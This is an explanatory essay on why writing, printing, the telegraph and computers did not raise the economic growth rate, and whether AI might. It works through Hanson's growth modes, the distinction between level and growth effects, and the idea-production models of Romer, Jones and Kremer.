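# Writing, printing, telegraphy and computing: why four information revolutions left the growth rate unchanged, and whether AI differs

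## What growth rates are, and what the four technologies changed

Writing, printing, the telegraph and the computer each made it far easier to store, copy, send or process information. Yet economists and historians usually trace the two great accelerations in economic growth to farming and industry, not to these inventions. Part of the explanation may be that an invention can make a society much richer without making it grow any faster afterwards. Artificial intelligence (AI) is another way of processing information, and some forecasters expect it to raise the growth rate even though the earlier technologies did not.

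### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year. Output means all the goods and services that people produce, valued at constant prices so that inflation does not pass for growth. Economists call the total for the whole planet world product. Growth compounds, since each year's percentage applies to a total that the year before has already enlarged, and so an economy with a steady growth rate doubles at regular intervals. The length of that interval is its doubling time. To find it, divide 70 by the percentage rate: 2% a year gives 35 years, 7% gives ten. (The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69, and the shortcut is accurate enough for the rates that real economies reach.)

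In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At those rates, the world economy doubles every 20 to 23 years.

Total output grows partly because population grows, so output per person grows more slowly than total output wherever population is rising. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) put the growth of U.S. output per person at a steady 1.8% a year over 125 years, which doubles it about every 39 years. The rate did vary somewhat. It was 1.75% between 1870 and 1929, 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s, and 1.74% after 1970. But a single trend line fits the whole period reasonably well, which is usually all economists mean when they call a growth rate constant.

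For most of history nobody measured output, so researchers use population in its place. Their justification is that until about 1500, as DeLong (2026) tells his graduate students in *WEEK 2*, better technology led to more people and not to better lives. When a new crop or tool raised the food supply, more children survived, and the larger population used up the gain until most people were again living near subsistence. Economists call this condition Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus. Under it, output grows at about the same rate as population, which archaeologists and geneticists can at least estimate. The estimates are poor, and DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley whose long series of world product many others have used, introduces such figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

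### Level effects and growth effects

A country that produces 100 units of output this year and grows at 2% a year will produce about 200 units in 35 years. Suppose an invention takes ten years to spread, and growth runs at 3% during those years before returning to 2%. Economists call this a level effect, because output is permanently larger than it would have been but the long-run growth rate is unchanged. If growth had instead stayed at 3%, the invention would have had a growth effect.

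| Years from now | No invention (2% throughout) | Level effect (3% for ten years, then 2%) | Growth effect (3% from now on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 35 | 200 | 220 | 281 |
| 100 | 724 | 799 | 1,922 |

With the level effect, the country is about 10% richer after ten years than it would have been without the invention, and still about 10% richer after a century. It reaches every milestone about five years early, which is a large gain from one invention. With the growth effect, the gap keeps widening, and after a century the country produces more than two and a half times what it would have produced otherwise. But output in year ten is 134 in both cases, so someone living through that decade could not have told from the output figures alone which kind of invention it was.

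The distinction between the level of output and its growth rate comes up in ordinary policy arguments. A cut in taxes on investment income permanently raises output but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, on the reasoning in the Tax Policy Center's *Tax Reform Affects The Level Of Economic Output*. So a claim that some change "boosts growth" can be true for ten years and false in the long run. Economists use growth models to decide which changes affect the level and which affect the growth rate, but the definitions do not depend on those models.

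### Total factor productivity

Output can rise because more people are working, because workers have more machines, or because the same people and machines produce more. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined inputs, measures the last of these. Economists usually use it to track technical progress.

Statisticians calculate growth in total factor productivity by subtraction, using a method that goes back to the economist Robert Solow. They subtract the growth of each input, weighted by its share of costs, from the growth of output. Suppose output grew by 3%, capital (buildings, equipment, software) by 3%, and labour by 1.5%, and that capital accounts for a third of costs and labour for two thirds. Capital and labour then each contribute one percentage point of the growth, and the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity.

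Because it is a remainder, it picks up more than inventions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the handbook behind the official American figures, lists technological change among its sources, along with better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses. It can also miss gains from technology. The Bureau counts software as capital, so if a firm's clerks process more orders because the firm bought them more software, the Bureau attributes some or all of the gain to extra capital. Labour productivity, the simpler measure of output per hour of work, would rise either way.

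The distinction between level effects and growth effects also applies to total factor productivity. An invention that raises it by 5% once will increase its growth rate only while firms are adopting the invention. Because calculating total factor productivity requires counts of hours and equipment, it is useful for judging the computer but not the invention of writing.

### Growth modes

A growth mode is a long period with a roughly steady growth rate, far faster than the rate in the period before it. The idea in this form comes mainly from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. By his figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years of hunting and gathering, doubling about every quarter of a million years. Output doubled about every 900 years under farming, and doubles about every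 15 years under industry.

Doubling every 900 years, as in the farming era, means growing a little under 0.08% a year, and doubling every 15 years, as in the industrial era, means growing about 4.7% a year. Over seventy years, the farming rate raises the world's output by between 5% and 6%, which nobody alive would notice among the good and bad harvests. The industrial rate multiplies output about 25 times over the same period. Growth was some 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and some 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. A rise from 2% to 3% a year would be a very welcome growth effect, but far too small to be a new growth mode.

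These doubling times are less exact than they look. They come from curves that Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted to 54 estimates of world product, most of them DeLong's, reaching back two million years. He tried two kinds of curve. The first adds together several economies, each growing at its own constant rate, and treats the largest as dominant. In this fit, the farming economy doubles every 860 years and the industrial economy, dominant from 1903, every 15 years. The fit also needs a period between them, starting in 1730, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret as a separate mode. The second kind of curve lets the old and new economies help or displace each other, and needs only three modes. In this fit, the farming economy doubles every 909 years and the industrial economy every 6.3 years, but the industrial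 mode does not finish taking over until 2020.

Hanson preferred the version with 6.3 years, and explained the slower growth actually observed by saying that the world was still in transition. By now the economy should have been speeding up towards doubling about every six years, a growth rate above 11%, but the IMF's figures are between 3% and 4%. The 15-year figure is better treated as a round number for the fast growth of the twentieth century, and today's growth is somewhat slower. This matters little for the comparison with farming, since even a doubling time of 20 years is 45 times shorter than farming's 900 years.

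Whether growth came in separate modes at all is also disputed. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, leans towards a continuous acceleration but calls the data ambiguous. Both camps agree that growth over the last two centuries or so has been far faster than anything before.

### What the four technologies did

Writing stored information, so a clay tablet could keep a number after the person who counted had forgotten it or died. The oldest known examples come from the city of Uruk in southern Iraq. The British Museum's text for *The first writing*, on Google Arts & Culture, dates the invention to about 3200 BC and attributes it to accounting rather than literature or scripture. One of the museum's tablets, which Teaching History with 100 Objects' *Mesopotamian writing tablet* dates to between 3300 and 3100 BC, measures eight centimetres by five and records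 quantities of barley. Writing may be older, because the Metropolitan Museum of Art notes that officials in Syria and Turkey may have used an early form of the script on clay and wood by the middle of the fourth millennium BC. In that case, writing took off in Uruk but began elsewhere.

Printing changed how information was copied. A scribe has to write out every copy, whereas a printer can set a page once and print as many identical sheets as paper and demand allow. Chinese printers used carved wooden blocks many centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but the relevant date for most of the European evidence is about 1450, when he began printing with movable metal type in Mainz.

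Before the electric telegraph, a message travelled no faster than the person, horse, ship or train that carried it, unless it was sent by beacon or semaphore tower. William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented an electric telegraph in Britain in 1837, and Samuel Morse opened his line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844.

Computers process information by following instructions to produce new data from the data they are given. Machines that do arithmetic are much older, but the general-purpose electronic computer dates from 1945, when engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed ENIAC. In 1948 a machine at the University of Manchester became the first to run a program held in its own electronic memory.

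### The puzzle

Writing, printing, the telegraph and the computer each greatly improved how people handle knowledge, but on the usual count economic growth has accelerated only twice since farming began. Historians call these accelerations the agricultural and industrial revolutions, naming neither after any of the four technologies. The dates do not match well either. In both of Hanson's fits, farming had become the dominant source of growth before 4500 BC, more than a thousand years before the tablets from Uruk. Gutenberg's press came almost three centuries before 1730, when growth first speeds up again in Hanson's fits. The telegraph arrived when industrial growth was already gathering speed, so its effect is the hardest to judge from dates alone. The computer came after the fast growth of the twentieth century had begun.

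Hanson drew the conclusion directly. Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, put writing and printing presses on a list of big changes that "do not cause an increase in the growth rate", and in the IEEE Spectrum article he added computers. (The telegraph is on neither list, though radio is on the earlier one.)

This is a puzzle because knowledge remains a leading candidate for the cause of the industrial acceleration. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, a rate the whole economy would reach only later. In 1750, world product still took around a century to double. He took the early growth in journals as weak evidence that the new mode rested on a new way of creating and spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who wrote for each other. Those specialists depended on writing and print, both of which had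 been available to Europeans long before 1750.

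## The argument that information technologies do not set the growth rate

The record of the four technologies gives sceptics an argument against the knowledge-based account, the view that growth modes begin when people find a new way of accumulating and applying knowledge. The argument has three premises:

1. Writing, printing, the telegraph and the computer each greatly improved the storage or transmission of knowledge.
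2. The growth rate did not change as a result.
3. If better ways of accumulating knowledge started growth modes, the growth rate should have changed.

The sceptic concludes that the knowledge-based account is wrong, or at least incomplete.

### How well the premises hold up

Hardly anyone disputes that the four technologies improved the storage or transmission of knowledge, but the benefits were not always shared equally. A clay tablet helped the scribes who could read it and did little directly for the farmers whose barley it recorded.

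Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, explains the Industrial Revolution largely by the growth of useful knowledge. Yet Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, accepts that earlier innovations, including the printing press, were too weak to "make much of a dent" in the very low growth rates of the time. For recent decades, Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum uses estimates of world output by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, as computers spread, and Hanson found no acceleration that he could credit to any particular technology.

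But those observations don't quite establish that growth stayed the same "as a result". Growth did speed up about three centuries after printing, and the dates alone can't show whether the press contributed. A steady growth rate also doesn't prove that an invention had no effect, because growth might have slowed without it.

The argument's main weakness is its premise about what should have happened to growth. The sceptic starts with storing and transmitting knowledge, then switches to accumulating it. The argument works only if these are the same thing, or if better storage and transmission reliably improve accumulation.

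The sceptic's argument also works only if the knowledge-based account implies that every better way of accumulating knowledge began a new growth mode. But someone can hold the weaker view that every growth mode began with such an improvement, which allows for improvements that began none. That view fits the whole record, though anyone who holds it still has to explain what the successful improvements had that writing and printing lacked. So the record is much better evidence that the account is incomplete than that it is wrong.

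### Hanson's remark, and his own explanation

Hanson made the comparison most bluntly in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, where he wrote that the key innovations behind the growth transitions, whatever they were, had been "far more potent than" such textbook examples as "fire, writing, computers, or plastics". Only two of those four are information technologies, and the list omits printing and the telegraph. The omission of printing probably means little, since his 2004 list included it.

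Hanson thinks that most innovations happen within a growth era and leave its growth rate alone. An economy, like a tractor, has many parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one part usually improves the whole only a little, and further improvements to that part help less each time. Innovators also use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. In *The Growth Groove Game*, a blog post on the causes of the great transitions, Hanson says that these two tendencies have roughly balanced within each era, and that most changes help to sustain an era's growth without altering its pattern. So writing could have been essential to growth in the farming era without causing a visible acceleration.

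Hanson still thinks the spread of knowledge matters to growth. In his post *A History Of Foom*, he argues that the main causes of faster growth have been better ways to share innovations. Early humans became able to copy each other's behaviour reliably. Farmers had long-distance trade routes along which domesticated seeds and animals could travel. Industry began, he argues, with farmers who ran many small local trials and reported the results to farmers elsewhere through scientific societies. By 2022, in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he had added natural selection to the series and concluded that all four transitions seemed to come from better ways of spreading innovations rather than creating them.

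This leaves him unusually vulnerable to the sceptical argument, because writing and printing are largely ways to spread what people know. He seems to have noticed this, since he added a note at the end of the 2022 post naming sex, language, writing, and electronic computing and communication as plausible candidates that did not seem to change the growth rate at the time. He called them "important enabling factors, but not sufficient on their own".

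That is more of a label than an explanation, but *A History Of Foom* begins to offer a better one. A domesticated seed carries the breeder's improvement inside it, so a farmer can use it without copying the breeder's behaviour in detail. Machines can carry improvements in the same way. A written description of a technique is useful only to a reader who can follow it and whose circumstances suit it. If this is the important difference, cheaper text would have done less for growth than its effect on books and letters suggests. The idea fits farming better than industry, though, because industrial specialists shared much of their knowledge through journals and meetings.

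### From past technologies to AI

A separate argument from the same record is that AI probably won't change the growth rate, because AI is an information technology and writing, printing, the telegraph and the computer did not change it. This induction doesn't depend on the argument against the knowledge-based account. Someone could think that knowledge had little to do with farming or industry and still expect AI to raise the growth rate by replacing workers, or credit knowledge with both transitions and expect no change because they think AI only moves existing knowledge around.

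The case for putting AI in this class comes largely from the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they argue that large models let people use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see the models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, and treat the effects of such systems as a separate question.

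Farrell went a little further in August 2025, writing in a passage that appears in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) that this perspective "pushes Singularity thinking to one side", meaning the expectation of a sudden break with past trends. Farrell and Shalizi's later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, describes AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". That comes close to the induction, although neither statement is a forecast of the growth rate.

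Philosophers have questioned whether language models should be classed with earlier information technologies. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the objection that photocopiers and printing presses cannot create new content, whereas language models often produce entirely new text. They first defend the comparison by arguing that much of this text has meaning only in a derivative sense. They then raise a harder case, in which models use new names to refer to new things. This would be easier to explain if the models had a limited form of agency. For growth, whether people can use a model's text matters more than whether it is meaningful in its own right, since a recipe for a better battery would raise output either way.

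Hanson accepts that past information technologies did not raise the growth rate, but he rejects the inference that AI won't either. In IEEE Spectrum he conceded that ever more capable machines had been replacing and aiding people for centuries "without sparking such an explosion" in growth. He argues that machines able to do most mental tasks as well as people would add to the supply of labour itself.

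Hanson is less certain than the article makes him look. On his blog, he complained that its opening was bolder than his last draft, which had said only that such a change "may" come. In the 2022 post he also admitted a doubt about his main scenario, in which computer copies of human brains do most of the work. He attributed the earlier transitions to better diffusion of innovations, but had expected this scenario to speed up growth for other reasons.

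### Which cases count

The conclusion that four information technologies produced no acceleration depends on what counts as an information technology. *The Growth Groove Game* lists more than twenty candidates for the key to human growth, including language, writing, printing, cities and science. Language is a way of sending information, and cities put people within reach of each other's ideas. Science is the hardest case for the argument, because Hanson's own bet is that the industrial transition was caused by the rise of networks of experts who shared techniques over long distances. If he is right and those networks count as an information revolution, then at least one information revolution did raise the growth rate.

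Both sides risk circularity. Sceptics can protect the claim that information technologies do not set the growth rate by classing writing as an information technology and science as something else, while those who think knowledge drives growth can reinterpret whatever came just before an acceleration as a way of accumulating knowledge. Hanson's rule that a feature must have become prominent at the right time partly guards against this. Anyone who credits writing with the rise of industry, for instance, has to explain why writing had a weak effect on growth before 1800 and a strong one afterwards.

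Whether writing counts as one of the great breaks also depends on what is measured. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who was debating Hanson at the time, argued in his 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that farming led to repeatable trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing. He cared about how fast human thought accumulates, and doubted that before writing a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much of it. By that measure writing belongs among the great breaks, but this doesn't change the record on output.

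A rough calculation gives a sense of how much depends on the class. Laplace's rule of succession turns a tally into a probability by adding one to the successes and two to the cases. Applied to several classes that might include AI, it gives these chances that the next member starts a new growth mode:

| Reference class | Successes so far | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, printing, telegraph, computer | 0 of 4 | 17% |
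| The same, plus language and cities as failures | 0 of 6 | 13% |
| The same four, plus science as a success | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Steam, electricity, internal combustion, computers, Internet, with steam as a success | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Stone tools, farming, engines | 3 of 3 | 80% |

None of these figures is a reliable forecast. The class headed by steam comes from *AI and the Economy* (2026), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has uses across most industries, keeps improving and makes other innovations possible. Whether steam caused the industrial acceleration is itself disputed. The class with the perfect score follows Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025), which names AI as the best candidate for a technology as fundamental as tools, farming or engines. Its members were chosen because they succeeded, so the 80% provides no evidence. The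 title of the paper *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) suggests yet another classification.

The same choice can decide a model's result. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a model of the climate and the economy. If AI is assumed to resemble earlier information and communications technologies, growth in output per person stays within the range of the standard scenarios that climate researchers use. If it is assumed to resemble past industrial revolutions, the growth rate is multiplied by about 2.3 and exceeds all of those scenarios. Starting from 2% a year, that increase would cut the time output per person takes to double from 35 years to about 15. It is still far smaller than the 60-fold increase in the growth rate that Hanson estimates for industry.

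Farming and industry are the only two exceptions, so a base rate can't support much. The four cases are not independent, since printing presupposes writing, and the telegraph and the computer both arrived within the industrial era. The exceptions may not have a common cause either. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* attributes the move to settled life and farming mainly to climate change at the end of the last ice age. The base rate also depends on which cases are counted. In Cato Unbound's *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (2006), Hanson complained of a steady stream of supposed revolutions said to be as big as the industrial one, when only two others in human history, farming and the arrival of humans, have been remotely as big. If the base rate includes everything that someone has hailed as a revolution, the chance that the next one will change the growth rate is tiny.

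Hanson also counts eras instead of technologies. By his figures, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so another transition looks due. This is compatible with individual inventions' poor record of changing the growth rate, because a transition could be coming without AI being its cause. But the argument rests on three eras, and Hanson wrote in 2000 that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new growth mode.

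### Knowledge as more than storage and transmission

People who think knowledge drives growth can best reply that storing and sending knowledge is only part of accumulating it. Someone must also have new ideas, find out which ones work and put them to use. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) divides cultural evolution into creation, transmission and selection. Gopnik and her co-authors similarly said in *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) that cultural evolution needs a balance of imitation and innovation. Their conclusion that language models were not innovators applied to the systems of 2023.

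Suppose a society has few people trying out new techniques and no good way to tell which ones work. Cheap books will then spread good and bad techniques alike, and will reach the limit of what they can do fairly soon. The growth rate should rise only when the society also gets better at trying out and judging new techniques.

Mokyr's history fits this argument. In a chapter on modern economic growth, he says that for most of the past, innovation was a by-product of ordinary work, apart from occasional flashes of insight that produced inventions such as the water mill or the printing press. Industry made innovation routine and sped up both invention and diffusion. He links the change to the Enlightenment's "Baconian program" of gathering knowledge of nature and putting it to practical use.

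The timing is also about right. *Chapter 6. Connect the Dots*, on the history of thought, credits printing with helping to trigger a change in how Europeans tested ideas about the physical world. It dates that change to about 300 years ago, some 250 years after printing arrived.

This version is weak because a defender can always explain a technology's failure to raise growth by saying that some other part was missing. The account isn't convincing unless it names the missing part in advance, or at least shows from separate evidence that it was missing. Mokyr can do this reasonably well for industry. The evidence for farming is thinner, and Hanson himself calls his trade-route explanation plausible, "though hardly surely" right.

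### Where the rival views disagree

Some people deny that each technology greatly improved the transmission of knowledge, at least for most of the workers who produced an economy's output, because few could read, buy books or afford telegrams. Others deny that growth stayed the same, or say that nobody can know. Those who doubt the old population estimates think the data could not have revealed a modest change, while those who see printing as a slow cause of industry think the change came late. DeLong's *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire* would support the view that the change came late if its account implies a delay. It credits language, settlement, writing and printing with turning individually forgetful people into a collective intelligence that can accumulate knowledge.

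More people reject the premise that growth should have changed than any other premise. Some economists reject it because they expect cheaper communication to have a level effect, meaning that output can rise a great deal without growing faster afterwards. Others reject it because they think slow-improving tasks hold back the whole economy. Mokyr rejects it because he thinks transmitting information was never enough to change the growth rate.

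People who expect AI to be different because it performs cognition can accept all three premises. They deny that AI belongs in the same class as writing, printing, the telegraph and the computer, and only the inductive argument assumes that it does.

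## The view that cheaper communication raises the level of output, not its growth rate

Many economists would expect a better way of copying or sending knowledge to raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. They reason from the idea production function, an equation that relates the flow of new ideas to the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. Whether the printing press or the computer should have permanently raised the growth rate depends mostly on one exponent in that equation and on what makes the number of researchers grow.

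### The idea production function

In its usual form the equation reads:

dA/dt = d × L^a × A^f

A is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so economists measure A by total factor productivity. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much people add to A in a year. L is the number of researchers. For most of history, L has to mean everyone who might have stumbled on something useful, since hardly anyone did research for a living.

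The exponent a describes how the number of researchers affects the rate at which they find ideas. If a = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they help each other. The exponent f describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive f means that earlier discoveries help, as the microscope helped biologists. A negative f means that the search gets harder because earlier researchers already found the easy ideas. Everything else that affects a researcher's productivity goes into d, which is unrelated to the d's in dA/dt.

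Cheaper communication raises d because it lowers the access cost, which is the difficulty of finding and using knowledge that someone else already has. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) began with an equation in which each researcher's output depends on the portion of existing knowledge the researcher can reach. He then assumed that everyone can reach all of it, because knowledge is nonrival: one engineer's use of a design doesn't stop another engineer from using it too. But a nonrival design can still be out of reach if the only copy is a manuscript in a distant monastery.

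Suppose researchers can reach only a quarter of the stock, so that A/4 replaces A in the equation, and a new technology then lets them reach half. Their output rises by a factor of 2^f, as if d had risen by that factor. This is a doubling if f = 1 and a rise of about 41% if f = 0.5. Starting from a quarter, though, access can double only twice before researchers can reach the whole stock. Cheaper communication may also spare researchers from repeating each other's work, but that gain ends once no work is repeated.

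### Romer's case, where growth rises for good

Romer set both f and a at 1, and counted researchers by their education instead of by the head. Dividing both sides of the equation by A then gives a growth rate of d × L, so doubling d permanently doubles the growth rate of ideas. Each 1% added to the stock of ideas makes researchers 1% more productive, so the next 1% takes no more effort than the last. In Romer's illustration, a college-educated engineer today has the same schooling as one a century ago, but is more productive because of what others have discovered in between.

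He acknowledged that unbounded growth depends on the choice of this exponent and is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose f = 1 partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

But the formula multiplies d by L, the number of researchers, so if doubling d doubles the growth rate, doubling L does too. A country that kept adding researchers should therefore have grown faster and faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction, which economists call a scale effect, is inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries. Their research effort grew enormously while their growth rates stayed roughly the same.

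### Jones's case, where the boost fades

Jones's remedy was to let f fall below 1. Dividing by A now gives a growth rate of d × L^a / A^(1−f). The stock of ideas appears in the denominator, so growth slows as ideas accumulate unless the number of researchers rises fast enough to compensate. For growth to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must rise at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at the same rate as population, n, the top rises at a × n a year, and the bottom rises at (1−f) times the growth rate of ideas. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

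growth rate = a × n / (1 − f)

This formula does not contain d. A higher d makes ideas arrive faster for a while, but further ideas then become hard to find sooner, and growth falls back to a rate that population growth sets.

If a = 1, f = 0.5 and n = 1%, ideas grow by 2% a year in the long run. If d then doubles, growth jumps to 4% and falls back towards 2%, quickly at first and more slowly later, reaching 3% after about 40 years. The stock of ideas ends up four times as large as it would have been, because doubling d multiplies the long-run stock by 2^(1/(1−f)), which here is 2 squared.

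The boost to growth fades much more slowly if population grows slowly. At the farming-era population growth rate of 0.077% a year, ideas grow at 0.154% a year in the long run. Doubling d raises that to 0.308% at first, and growth takes about 525 years to fall halfway back.

| Years after d doubles | Growth of ideas, n = 1% | Ideas compared with no doubling | Growth of ideas, n = 0.077% | Ideas compared with no doubling |
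|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0 times | 0.31% | 1.0 times |
| 40 | 3.0% | 1.8 times | 0.30% | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 2.5% | 2.7 times | 0.29% | 1.2 times |
| 500 | 2.0% | 4.0 times | 0.23% | 1.7 times |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 4.0 times | 0.20% | 2.4 times |
| Long run | 2.0% | 4.0 times | 0.15% | 4.0 times |

A historian with one rough population estimate for every few centuries could easily mistake the farming-era version for a faster growth rate, since growth is still about 30% above its old level after a thousand years. The halfway time is about 0.405 divided by a × n, or 40 years when a × n is 1%, and does not depend on f.

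The result also assumes that d rises once and then stops. If d instead grows at a rate h, the long-run growth rate becomes (a × n + h) / (1 − f). With the numbers above, a d that rises by 1% a year keeps growth at 4% for as long as the rise continues. This matters for computers, which kept getting cheaper and faster for decades. It matters less for writing or the press, unless the slow spread of literacy counts as a continuing rise in d.

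### Ideas that cross borders

The same exponent determines what happens when two countries that have worked separately start to share what they know. *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (Rivera-Batiz and Romer, 1991) showed that closer integration between two similar developed economies can permanently raise the world's growth rate if it lets the world exploit increasing returns to scale in research. The integration can come through trade in goods or through larger flows of ideas. This is about the closest growth theory comes to a formal argument that a telegraph cable should raise the growth rate.

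In a simplified version, two countries of equal size have each discovered different things and are then connected, so every researcher can draw on twice as many ideas. With f = 1, growth doubles and stays doubled. With f = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, growth jumps from 2% to about 2.8% and then drifts back to 2%, so the connection permanently raises the level of ideas but not their growth rate. Each country ends up with four times the ideas it would have had alone. The first doubling comes at once from the other country's stock, and the second comes from the faster research that follows.

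Connection between countries has never been complete. *Globalization and Growth* (2015) reports substantial international spillovers of knowledge, but cites several studies that found them far from complete. The studies it names date from the 1990s, after more than a century of telegraphs and telephones but before most people had the Internet.

### Has research become less productive?

The best-known evidence on whether f is 1 or less comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper divides the growth rate of some quantity, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers working to raise it, and calls the result research productivity. If f = 1 and a = 1, research productivity should stay constant, but the paper finds it falling in every case it examined. The most striking case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer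 chip about every two years. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), includes estimates for the whole American economy. Research output is measured as growth in total factor productivity in each decade. Research input is measured as an effective number of researchers, which is investment in research, software and similar products divided by the earnings of college-educated men. Since the 1930s this number has risen by a factor of 23, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or more than 5% a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in research input, since growth in total factor productivity itself fell by less than half.

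One defence of Romer's assumption that research productivity is constant is that the economy keeps inventing new products, so researchers are spread over more of them and the number working on each stays about the same. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests this defence by measuring research productivity for separate products, and the evidence goes against it. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and it fell in more than 85% of the firms in the paper's sample. The paper also points out that constant research productivity is equivalent to research subsidies having a permanent effect on growth, so the finding counts against both.

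The newest work disputes where the decline happens. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising, and that a given rise in patents is associated with about as much productivity growth as before. The growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. An earlier version, published as a Census Bureau working paper in 2025, used a panel that followed every American firm's patenting for 46 years.

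If patents are a fair count of ideas, researchers have not become worse at finding them. The method that Bloom and his co-authors used can't detect this because, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains, it infers research productivity from productivity growth and the number of researchers. Anything else that slows growth therefore looks like a shortage of ideas. The dispute matters less for the level-effect argument than the titles suggest, because A in the equation is productivity, and growth in productivity per researcher has fallen whichever side is right. It does matter for the choice of f. If something other than a shortage of ideas is holding firms back, the fall in measured research productivity overstates how quickly ideas run out.

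If f were above 1, growth would accelerate even with a constant number of researchers, and the acceleration itself would increase. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, ruled this out because growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century but did not rise nearly as much again in the twentieth.

The values of 1 and 0.5 for a and f in the example are probably generous. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that, in our notation, puts a / (1 − f) at about 0.32 for the American economy. If a = 1, then f is about −2. Doubling d would then raise the long-run stock of ideas by only 25%, compared with a fourfold rise in the example. The boost would also fade faster, because American research effort has been growing by 4.3% a year, far faster than population.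 Growth would be halfway back to normal in a little over nine years.

Research effort can't outgrow population indefinitely, because a country eventually runs out of people to turn into researchers. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of rising education, better allocation of workers and rising research intensity around the world. The steady growth of the twentieth century may therefore partly reflect a series of level effects, each starting before the temporary growth from the last had faded.

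### When population depends on technology

The main objection to the level-effect argument is that Jones's formula takes population growth, n, as given, although under Malthusian conditions it depended on technology. Kremer builds this dependence into his model. Because land is fixed, the number of people a given technology can support depends on land's share of income, which Kremer generously estimates at a third. A 1% improvement in technology then supports 3% more people.

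He also assumes that, other things equal, a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, which in turn support a larger population. The farming-era example above leaves out this loop. In it, ideas grow at 0.154% a year and population at 0.077%, but ideas growing that fast would have supported population growth of about 0.46% a year.

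To put the loop into the equation, write s for land's share of income. Population is then proportional to A^(1/s). Using this in place of L gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+e), where e = a/s − (1 − f)

Here c is d times a constant, and the growth rate of ideas is c × A^e. If e is above zero, growth speeds up as ideas accumulate, even when f is below 1. For example, e is 2.5 when a = 1, f = 0.5 and s = 1/3.

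Doubling d doubles c, so growth doubles at once, and it does not fall back as it does in Jones's case. Faster discovery still makes further ideas harder to find, but it also lets the economy feed more people, who can look for them. Doubling c halves the time technology takes to reach any given level, and so halves the time until the takeoff, the date at which growth in the equation exceeds any limit.

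If population again starts out growing at 0.077% a year, these numbers put takeoff about 1,560 years away, or about 780 years away if d doubles. After 525 years, when Jones's boost would be half gone, population is growing at about 0.47% a year with the doubling and 0.12% without it. The gap between the two growth rates widens instead of closing, so the level-only result fails.

The objection depends on the loop surviving as ideas get harder to find. Each 1% added to the stock of ideas makes the next 1% harder to find, so the extra people those ideas support must outweigh the extra difficulty. With Kremer's estimates of a = 6/5 and f = 2/5, the margin is wide: each 1% rise in ideas requires 0.5% more researchers to keep ideas growing at the same rate, and supports 3% more people. He derived these estimates by assuming that modern growth has settled at Jones's long-run rate and that population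 growth in earlier times was proportional to population. Others dispute how well that earlier pattern fits the data.

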